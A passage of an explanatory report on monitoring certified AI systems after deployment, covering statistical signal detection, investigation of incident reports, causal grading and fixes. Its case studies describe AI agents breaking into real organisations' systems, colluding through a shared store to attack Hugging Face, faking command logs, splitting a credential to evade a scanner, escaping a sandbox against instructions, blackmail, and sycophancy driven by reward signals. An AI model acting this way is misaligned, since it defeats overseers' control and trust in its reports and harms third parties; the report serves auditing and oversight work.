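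Shrinkage makes a real but rare harm take longer to stand out. Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, try to shorten this delay by using evidence about similar harms when assessing each one. Doctors may record much the same swelling as "eyelid oedema" or "periorbital oedema", and ordinary methods count the two separately. For each term, the new method starts from the data on closely related terms for the same drug, and gives more weight to the closer ones.

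Haguinet and his colleagues at the drug company GSK tested borrowing on 69 drugs and 2,337 side effects taken from later changes to the American labels. The ordinary information component flagged 50% of these side effects. Borrowing raised this to 57%, and the alerts came five months earlier on average, but it also produced enough additional false alarms to make the overall scores slightly lower. Because the ordinary method missed half of the known side effects, a lack of alerts from it cannot show that a product is safe.

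People have no standard vocabulary for what goes wrong with AI. One user may report that a chatbot "encouraged self-harm" and another that it "praised me for not eating". Reports would benefit from a detailed dictionary of terms like those medicine has had for decades, but somebody would first have to establish which AI harms resemble each other.

### A test that allows constant checking

A drug regulator can wait for a monthly table, but an AI agent may hold millions of conversations a day, so a certification body would want to check for a pattern after every report. Ordinary significance tests are unreliable when used this way, because a test at the 5% level will eventually give an alert by chance if it is repeated often enough.

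Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way around the problem. (Jessica Dai also led the later proposal for aggregated individual reporting.) Their method tests whether some group accounts for more of the reports than its size would justify:

1. The administrator of the database lists the groups to watch. They may be kinds of people or batches of a medicine, and they could equally be versions of a model.
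2. For each group, she finds its share of all users, μ₀.
3. She chooses a factor β, such as 2, and the probability of a false alarm that she will tolerate, α.
4. After every report, software updates a score for each group.
5. If a group's score passes a fixed limit, she has good evidence that its share of the reports exceeds β × μ₀.

Dai and her co-authors try several ways of calculating the score. The most useful one works like a series of bets. Each group starts with a stake of 1, and every report multiplies the stake by

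1 + λ(*x* − βμ₀)

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it does not. The software sets λ, the boldness of the bet, between 0 and 1 on the basis of earlier reports. The limit is the number of groups divided by α.

Suppose the new version in the example handles 10% of conversations and β is 2, so the test checks whether the version accounts for more than 20% of the self-harm reports. With the largest bet allowed, a report on the new version multiplies the stake by 1.8 and a report on any other version multiplies it by 0.8. If the true share is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a one in 200 chance of ever multiplying his stake by 200, however long he plays. If the administrator watches ten versions with an α of 5%, the limit is 10/0.05 = 200, so the chance of any false alarm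 is at most 5% no matter how often the administrator looks.

In the example, 40 of the 100 self-harm reports concern the new version. At that rate, the stake grows by about 11% with each report and passes 200 after roughly 52 reports. The real algorithm would need somewhat more reports because it starts with cautious bets.

An alarm shows that a group has too many reports. To conclude that the group also suffers too much harm, the administrator has to assume a limit, *b*, on how much more readily the group reports a given harm than the average user does. The group's risk is then at least β/*b* times the average. If β is 2 and the new version's users report at most 1.25 times as readily as the average user, their risk is at least 1.6 times the average.

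The method assumes that the administrator knows the make-up of the user base, that reports are independent of each other, and that no group over-reports beyond the limit. Dai and her co-authors explain how to relax the first two assumptions, for instance when a group's share of users changes over time. The third is harder to defend, because nobody can tell from the reports alone how readily people report. The newspaper story in the earlier example would break this assumption, and the test would then correctly detect excess reports but raise a false alarm about harm.

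The first of two datasets used to test the method was the real sequence of American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, divided into 29 groups by age and sex. The method raised the alarm for men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on β and the scoring method. The betting version with β at 2 needed 61 reports, a very small number for a national vaccination campaign, and would have raised the alarm on 23 March 2021. This was a replay, and the researchers chose myocarditis because they already knew the outcome. Young men also get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so their share of the reports would not by itself have shown that the vaccine was responsible.

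The second, harder set contained 183,000 rejected applicants for American mortgages in 2019, in 115 groups by age, sex and race, and the team simulated who would complain. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed 403 to 638 reports on average; with β at 1.8, it needed 4,629 to 16,425. A cruder version of the test was faster, but in one simulation, where the applicants with the weakest finances complained most, the groups it flagged first averaged only 5% above the normal risk. It therefore makes sense to start with a low β and raise it if alarms come quickly, which is mathematically valid. It also makes sense to treat an early alarm as a reason to collect better data.

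### What distorts the counts and what logs can correct

For most of the distortions that trouble drug regulators, AI companies have a remedy in their logs.

**Duplicates** are the simplest source of noise. Suppose that 25 of the 40 self-harm reports are about a single conversation that spread as a screenshot. Counting that conversation once leaves 16 conversations, which lowers the PRR from 4.0 to 1.6 and removes the alert. If each report includes a conversation number, software can merge the duplicates in seconds. It should not merge different conversations that contain the same words, because 25 users who each received the same dangerous answer are 25 failures.

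Campaigns are harder to handle because the reports may be genuine. A competitor or pressure group can ask its supporters to provoke the model and report whatever happens. Matching reports to the logs removes invented ones, and counting each user account once limits the volume. The remaining reports are useful as flaw reports, but they reveal little about how often the model fails in ordinary use.

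When a news story may have caused a surge in reports, reviewers need evidence that does not depend on anyone's decision to report. They could read a random sample of conversations from before the story appeared, since afterwards curious people will try to reproduce the failure. If the older versions fail once in 5,000 conversations, a sample of 50,000 should contain about ten failures. If the newer version fails four times as often, a sample of the same size should contain about 40. If both samples contain about ten, the news story is the most likely explanation for the surge.

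Random samples, like tests, miss rare failures. To find those, the provider would have to run a classifier over all its traffic and have people check some of what it flags. They should also check a sample of what it does not flag, because the classifier may miss the failure more often in one version's writing style than in another's.

The analyst can correct for **growth in users** by dividing the number of reports by the number of conversations, as in the table above. But failures per action may be a fairer measure, because an agent that takes 500 actions in one conversation has more chances to delete a file than a chatbot that answers one question.

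**Uneven willingness to report** distorts report counts. The sequential test has to rely on an assumption about it, but logs could measure it. Suppose reviewers find 500 failures in a sample from a consumer app and 500 in a sample from a business tool. If users had reported 50 of the app's failures and ten of the business tool's, each report from the app represents ten failures and each report from the business tool represents 50. This would replace the guess about *b* with an estimate, at least for failures common enough to sample. The estimate would need regular updating, because a change as small as a redesigned complaint button could quickly make it wrong.

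Finally, many reports of one harm can hide a problem with another. If the new version also prompts 2,000 complaints about invented refund rules, its 40 self-harm reports become 40 out of 3,000, and the PRR drops from 4.0 to 1.3 even though nothing about self-harm has changed. Leaving the refund complaints out of the total brings the PRR back to 4.0, but an analyst has to think of doing so. The refund complaints don't affect the number of self-harm reports per million conversations.

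### Phases borrowed from public health

Public databases of AI incidents have no logs behind them, so their users need another way to interpret a rising count. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow one from epidemiology. Health agencies rarely know exactly how many people have a disease, but they can often tell whether an outbreak is beginning, spreading or settling down. The paper sorts each type of AI harm into one of six phases:

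- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
- expanding rapidly, with no effective controls
- endemic (persistently common) and uncontrolled
- endemic but partly controlled
- rare because controls work

To choose a phase, analysts first correct the counts for late reporting, growth in use and media attention, then look for points where the level or trend changes.

Self-driving cars allow an unusually good check on news-based incident reports, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to declare their mileage each year. Abraham and her co-authors compared these records with the incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from the news. The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and allowing for delays helped little. The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about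 10% expected by chance. The mismatch is partly because the database includes Teslas under human supervision, while the state's records include minor bumps that no journalist would write about. Even so, news reports were almost useless for tracking collisions in an industry that journalists follow closely.

The number of incidents reported in the news stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall is small enough to be chance, but nobody could have looked for it without the mileage figures.

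Deepfakes have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. The team estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects among programmers, which is at best loosely related to how many fakes people make. After the corrections, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the surge in raw counts, and it stayed high for the next 43 months. The formal rules would have classed deepfakes as "endemic but partly controlled", but the team chose "uncontrolled" because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced the problem.

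They accept that such judgement is unavoidable and recommend that expert panels, not formulas, declare the phase. That is sensible, but little evidence supports it. In the car example, the authors acted as the panel, in a paper that also analyses the official records. The changes they identified were companies entering and leaving California, not cars becoming more or less safe. A fair test would give the news reports to experts who had never seen the official data.

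A phase describes a type of harm across a whole industry, so it cannot show whether one certificate is still true. It could help a certification body decide what to test and how often. For example, if prompt injections were expanding rapidly, three months between tests would be too long for agents that read strangers' emails.

### Who should do the calculation

The best of these methods need the number of conversations on each version, which usually only the provider or the deployer has. That company could calculate its own signals, since it knows the product and can search the logs without showing customers' conversations to outsiders. But it would also choose the categories, the comparison and the threshold, and each choice can hide an unwelcome pattern. The EU tried something similar with drug manufacturers and has given it up.

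Most of the calculation needs only totals, so giving the certification body all the logs would be excessive. California's rule for self-driving cars is a better model. A certificate could require its holder to declare every week how many conversations and actions each version handled in each service. The certification body would receive the reports directly, fix the categories and thresholds in advance, and run the test itself. No known certification scheme works this way yet, and Abraham et al. still list checks against companies' internal records as future work.

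The certificate holder would have a reason to inflate its conversation totals, since a higher total lowers the reported failure rate. It could do this by counting automated tests and conversations that users abandon after one word. An auditor can check the totals against billing records, and the terms of the certificate can define what counts as a conversation.

Random samples need similar protection. The holder could first submit a sealed list of conversation numbers, and the certification body could then draw the sample from it, so that neither side could pick convenient cases. Reviewers could read the conversations on the holder's own systems, with names removed, and take away only the counts. They would still see some private details, which is a reason to keep the samples small and to draw them mainly when reports have already raised concern.

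Some holders will refuse to supply the totals, perhaps because their traffic is a trade secret. The certification body should then work from the reports alone and leave the holder to show that publicity or growth explains an alert. A holder with an innocent explanation would have good reason to supply the totals.

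## Confirming a report and finding its cause

An analyst who finds a pattern in the reports still doesn't know whether the certified system has a fault. Someone has to investigate individual reports to establish what happened, why, and how often it would happen again.

Suppose an airline's AI agent promises a passenger a refund that the airline does not offer. The airline refuses to pay, and the passenger sends a screenshot of the promise to the certification body.

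### Sorting reports by severity

The certification body first has to decide how quickly to act. It should ask whether the harm is continuing, whether anyone can undo it, and how bad the next case could be. A report of a false promise about a refund can wait a few days because the airline can pay the money back, but a report that the agent is deleting bookings needs a faster response.

METR (2026) has two further scales for incidents involving agents, which rate how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user allowed and what it did to avoid detection. Concealment deserves high priority even when it has done little harm, because investigators can no longer rely on the agent's own account of its work.

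Most reports will be minor. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. About 90% of these episodes took extra effort or reduced trust but caused no irreversible damage. But severity is hard to judge consistently. Two researchers who rated the same 100 episodes agreed on the severity of 71%, and an AI judge matched their final rating in 64%. A certification body could limit the effect of such disagreements by using only three or four severity levels and moving doubtful cases up one level.

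### Replaying the conversation

The airline can use the conversation number to find the full log, which should identify the model version, tools, settings and system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). An authentic log settles whether the agent made the promise. Replaying the conversation can show how often the agent would make the promise again, and under what conditions.

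Suppose a tester replays the conversation 20 times and gets a correct answer every time. This does not refute the passenger's report, because a model's output varies from run to run. If the agent fails in 2% of runs, the probability that all 20 replays miss the failure is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

or about two in three. The table shows how the odds change with the failure rate.

| Failure rate per run | Chance that 20 replays all miss it | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it |
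|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 5 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The tester may also be replaying something different from what the passenger saw. The provider may have updated the model, the agent may have had a memory of earlier conversations with the passenger, or a tool may have behaved differently that day. Suppose the tester finds in the log that the agent's lookup of the fare rules timed out. In her own copy the lookup works, and the agent makes one false promise in 1,000 runs. When she makes the lookup time out, it makes 20 in 1,000 runs. If the timeout made no difference, at least 20 of the 21 failures would fall in the timeout runs only about once in 100,000 experiments.

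Twenty failures in 1,000 runs give a 95% interval of 1.3% to 3.1%. If 5,000 refund conversations a day run into a timeout, the airline can expect 65 to 155 false promises a day, provided that other passengers' questions are as likely to cause the failure as the reported one. The tester can check this by varying the wording. She would learn more about the airline's traffic by replaying 50 real refund questions 20 times each than by replaying one question 1,000 times. If nearly all the failures come from two of the 50, the fault affects a narrower range of questions than the first test suggested.

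She also has to simulate any tool that can do damage, or an agent that once deleted a database might delete another during the replay.

Long tasks are harder to replay. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so Anthropic's researchers restarted them from chosen points instead of the beginning.

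Restarting in the middle can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. Anthropic cautions that a model may misbehave in a replay partly because it is continuing misbehaviour from earlier in the transcript. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models refuse far more often than older ones to continue a transcript that already contains misbehaviour, which could make a dangerous model look safe. Starting some replays before the first bad step guards against both errors but takes more computing time.

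Replays can also show that a good outcome was lucky. One of the Claude models stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that its target was real, but in most of the replays it carried on.

### Which causes count against the certificate

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include the training, the system prompt and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not imply that a model thinks like a person. In the refund case, the timeout is a contextual factor. The agent also made a cognitive error by guessing the rule instead of saying that it couldn't look the rule up, and the tendency to guess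 may come from its training.

A certification body needs a different division, based on which part failed and whether the certificate covers that part.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Does it count against the certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The failure persists with other system prompts and tools | Yes, and other certified agents built on the model need testing |
| System prompt | Rewriting the prompt changes the failure rate | Yes, if it is the certified prompt |
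| Filters | A filter missed the harmful content or was switched off | Yes, if the filter was running as certified |
| Tools | The failure follows an error, a timeout or a wrong result | Yes, if the scope includes the tool |
| Deployer's configuration | The failure disappears under the certified settings | Only if the scope allows the deployer's settings |
| User's instructions | The user asked for the action or left it unclear | Only if the agent should have refused or asked first |
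| Attacker | The agent followed instructions that an outsider had planted | Yes, if the certificate covers resistance to such attacks |

The invented refund counts against the certificate if its scope includes the lookup tool, because every such tool times out occasionally and a certified agent should be able to handle that. If the airline had switched off a filter that the certificate requires, the failure would be weak evidence about the certified configuration. But the airline would have no right to advertise the certificate, since it would be running a different system.

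The row on users' instructions is the hardest to apply. In 27% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the agent misread what the programmer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the programmer had left something important out of the request. A certificate can require an agent to ask before it does something irreversible based on a guess, though it can't require the agent to know what a user left unsaid.

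Experts often disagree about causes. The two researchers in that study assigned the same cause to only 65% of episodes, their lowest rate of agreement on any question. An investigator should therefore list every cause the evidence supports, and be free to conclude that the cause is unknown.

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but an investigator should treat what they write as a hypothesis to test. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) repeatedly re-ran scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail, starting from different points in its reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive.

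Anthropic made this mistake with its own incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that the internet around them was simulated. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written database entry, likewise attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments.

Anthropic's researchers then tested the explanation on Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. They replayed the transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it kept acting outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. It abandoned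 its original route to the upload only when the transcript included a line explicitly stating that the host was on the live internet.

A mistaken belief therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In September Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence with bias and pursued its task recklessly. The misconfiguration and the model had both contributed, so repairing the network alone would not have fixed the model's behaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training, but a certification body can conclude that a model is at fault without knowing how the fault arose.

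### Grading the evidence

Drug-safety experts use a scale developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre to grade how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. The grades are certain, probable, possible and unlikely, with two more categories for cases that need more information and cases that nobody can assess. A certification body could use the same terms to grade how likely it is that a fault in the certified system caused the reported event.

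| Grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Certain | An authentic log of the event, from a version and settings within scope; replays that reproduce it; and a test in which changing only the suspected part changes the failure rate |
| Probable | The same log and no other explanation that fits as well, but no successful replay or no test that isolates the part |
| Possible | A credible account with the version or settings missing, or with another explanation that fits equally well |
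| Unlikely | A log that contradicts the report, or good evidence of a cause outside the certified system |
| Awaiting information | The records exist, but the investigator does not have them yet |
| Unassessable | The necessary records no longer exist |

The refund case would be graded "certain". If nobody had tested the timeout, it would still be "probable", even after 1,000 replays that did not reproduce the failure, because the log proves that the agent made the promise. A holder that deleted records it had agreed to keep should not benefit from an "unassessable" grade. The certification body could grade the report "probable" in that case unless the holder produced evidence against it.

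These grades leave a lot to judgement. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, had pairs of experienced assessors grade 48 hospital cases on the medical scale. The pairs agreed on 34 cases. Agreement was complete for "certain" but only 55% for "probable". Agreement was lower, at 22 cases, with a flowchart meant to make grading more objective. Two people should therefore grade each serious AI report independently and discuss any difference.

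Missing information also lowers grades. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) applied a standard set of questions to 723 American drug reports. Three of the questions scored zero every time because the reports lacked the necessary facts, such as the amount of the drug in the patient's blood. GPT-5.2, an older model, initially gave the same overall grade as the human experts in only 45% of cases, partly because it often inferred the timing of a reaction when the dates were missing. An AI assistant that did this would give weak reports too high a grade.

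Although a drug signal typically needs more than one case, according to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*, one well-documented AI failure can be enough.

### The records an investigator needs

To reach the higher grades, an investigator needs more than the transcript. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep:

- the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and the model's written reasoning
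- settings that affect randomness, such as the temperature (how much the output varies) and the random seed
- a change log for each version, covering training as well as code
- the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, with any errors
- how the agent got access to the tool, for example with the user's password or its own account

They do not expect the initial report to include all of this. It could contain a redacted log, the exact version of the model and a description of the tools. Investigators could ask for the rest, and in severe cases for access to that version in the same environment.

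The reasoning matters because the same failure can have different causes that need different repairs. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker make Copilot reveal private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as an attacker's or had recognised them and complied anyway.

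### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Even an investigator with very good access may depend heavily on the company under investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another in an internal software store. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

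METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of model usage for the analysis, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and select passages for people to check.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through the software store, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the prescribed method. The instructions clearly ruled out other methods, but agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The impossible exercises, the shared store and the models all contributed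 to the attack.

About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on Sol with its cyberattack filters switched off. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this.

METR could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered some records. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of a command, though only in small experiments. Companies should store logs where the agent cannot change them.

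OpenAI also chose the first transcripts, about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. METR then traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts and estimated that it had transcripts of the agents that wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back many transcripts, METR would have found messages that matched none of the transcripts it had. A certification body could similarly check a provider's transcripts against a deployer's payment records.

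The choice of Sol as analyst is harder to defend, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out. Sol often took the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another developer's model would be a better choice, and one with openly published weights could run on the company's premises without exposing the company's secrets to a competitor.

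OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information too. METR says that, apart from the redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Anthropic redacted far more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR was free to disclose that this evidence had been redacted. For its own cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic has promised METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

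An outside investigator has to rely on the developer's logs, but should not let the developer choose the questions, the sample, the analyst or the budget. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* connects the $400,000 cost to SB 813, a bill the state's legislature has passed, under which California would certify independent verification organisations by 2028. A certification body could cover such costs from a fund that all certificate holders pay into, so that no investigation depends on whether the company being investigated is willing to pay for it.

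### Privacy and the storage of logs

METR read transcripts of tests, but someone investigating the refund case would read a passenger's conversation. The passenger can consent when she files her report, if the form explains who will read the conversation. The airline has reason to keep its system prompt confidential, but it could agree to disclose the prompt to investigators when it applies for the certificate.

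An investigator would also want to search other passengers' conversations for similar failures, but could hardly ask thousands of people for permission. EU data protection law allows some uses of personal data without consent, but investigators still shouldn't have unlimited access. The airline should tell customers in advance that investigators may search conversations, and let software do the searching. People should read only the matches, with names removed. The same limits should apply when someone reports that her address was leaked in a conversation she wasn't part of.

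Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. They recommend a similar arrangement, with longer storage for agents that do risky things such as making purchases. But a fault can go unnoticed for longer than 30 days. Anthropic took about two months to detect its model's false tip to the police. If outsiders test an agent every three months, four months of logs would usually let an investigator trace a newly discovered fault back to the previous round of tests. Records of versions and settings contain little personal information, so the holder could keep them for as long as the certificate lasts. Once a report arrives, the holder should stop the automatic deletion of the conversation it concerns.

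Some business customers have agreements that stop the provider from storing their conversations. This protects their privacy, but it may leave an investigator with only a screenshot. A deployer with such an agreement should keep its own logs, or the certificate should warn buyers that nobody will be able to investigate most reports about its service.

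## Fixing the fault and testing the fix

Suppose an investigator has traced the airline agent's false refund promises to a fare lookup that times out. The airline must now stop the promises, and somebody must check that the fix worked and didn't make the agent worse at something else.

### Kinds of fix

| Fix | Typical speed | What it reaches | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | Every failure that depends on the tool | Customers lose the feature |
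| Change the system prompt | Hours | Behaviour that the model will adjust when told to | Unrelated behaviour can change too |
| Add a filter | Days to weeks | Content or actions that the filter recognises | Some harmless requests get blocked |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day | Everything the update changed | Old faults return and improvements disappear |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | The model's own tendencies, in every service that uses it | Almost any behaviour can change |

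The speeds are rough estimates, based partly on the cases below.

The airline can do some of this alone. It could stop the agent from discussing refunds, instruct it to pass the customer to staff when the lookup fails, or block any promise of a refund that doesn't follow a successful lookup. Only the provider can retrain the model, and the airline can go back to an earlier version only if the provider still offers it. A rollback helps only if an update caused the fault. If the agent has always guessed when a lookup times out, the earlier version will guess too.

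Quick fixes give people time to prepare slower ones. The airline could stop the agent from handling refunds within the hour, then spend a few days writing and testing a better rule. The provider could then decide whether guessing after a failed lookup is common enough to justify retraining. But if the complaints stop after the first step, the airline and the provider may never take the others.

### The GPT-4o update

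OpenAI dealt with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 by changing the system prompt and rolling back the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together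 had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it. A former OpenAI safety researcher also pointed out this gap to Fortune (2025).

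The only warning came from some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. They said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and the testers' impressions, and it went with the numbers.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints soon followed, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea. OpenAI was watching usage and internal signals as well as feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so despite the quick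 response, a great many people used the faulty version for three or four days.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. The company also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

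These are good changes, but it is hard to say whether they would have stopped this launch. Testers probably find something slightly off about many updates that turn out to be fine. A company that wants to use such impressions has to decide beforehand how many testers must have doubts for it to delay a release, or it will again let the scores override them. A certification body should ask for the testers' written doubts along with the scores. It should also treat users' approval only as evidence of what users like, since that approval was part of the problem in this case.

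### Faults that users noticed and tests missed

A fault can also appear when nobody has updated the model. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made the answers worse, as *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes:

- A routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs.
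- A misconfiguration made the model occasionally choose very unlikely characters, so that Thai or Chinese text appeared in English answers.
- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

From 5 August, the routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across its servers, and two days later the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The peak was 0.18% of requests for customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon, and below 0.0004% for those who reached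 it through Google. A tester who used Google's service would almost certainly have found nothing wrong, so tests for a certificate have to reach the model by the same route as the customers' requests.

Users noticed the decline, but Anthropic's tests did not capture it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still answer a test question correctly. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, according to the company's account, which Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Anthropic thanked users in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

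The compiler bug also shows how one fix can hide the need for another. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related symptom. When they removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the root cause, they exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been masking. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. That was sensible, because a rollback takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to prove the cause first.

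Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems customers use. A software engineer quoted by InfoQ objected that the company was relying on model evaluations when it seemed to lack ordinary unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. He has a point, since a small check on the code that picks the next word takes far less computing than thousands of test conversations.

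Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, this time because of changes to a product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug deleted it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful |
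| An instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell |

The instruction limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and limited the text between actions to 25. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3%. The deletion bug had got past code reviews, automated tests and the company's own staff. It was hard to reproduce partly because Anthropic was running unrelated experiments internally, one of which hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more employees use the exact public version.

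In both years, then, the company's testers used something slightly different from what its customers used. Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made the 2026 repairs possible.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the closest thing to a full account of a report, a fix and a retest. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model built to work alone for long periods. In one case, a user told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then submitted them to GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead of looking for a way out. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two to get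 it through.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. Then it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI restored limited access because it judged the missed actions to be low in severity.

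A certification body might be less relaxed. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. This was a near miss, since the command did no damage only because it timed out. OpenAI also doesn't say how many actions the safeguards caught or missed. Its assurance about the safeguards covers only the deployment it describes. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI reported no serious evasion of them since restoring access, and the next day it disclosed that agents in a test with reduced safeguards had broken into Hugging Face.

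### Turning one report into a family of tests

Replaying the reported conversation is the obvious way to test a fix, but an agent can pass that test and still make the same mistake with the next passenger. The tester needs a family of related tests. For the invented refund it would include:

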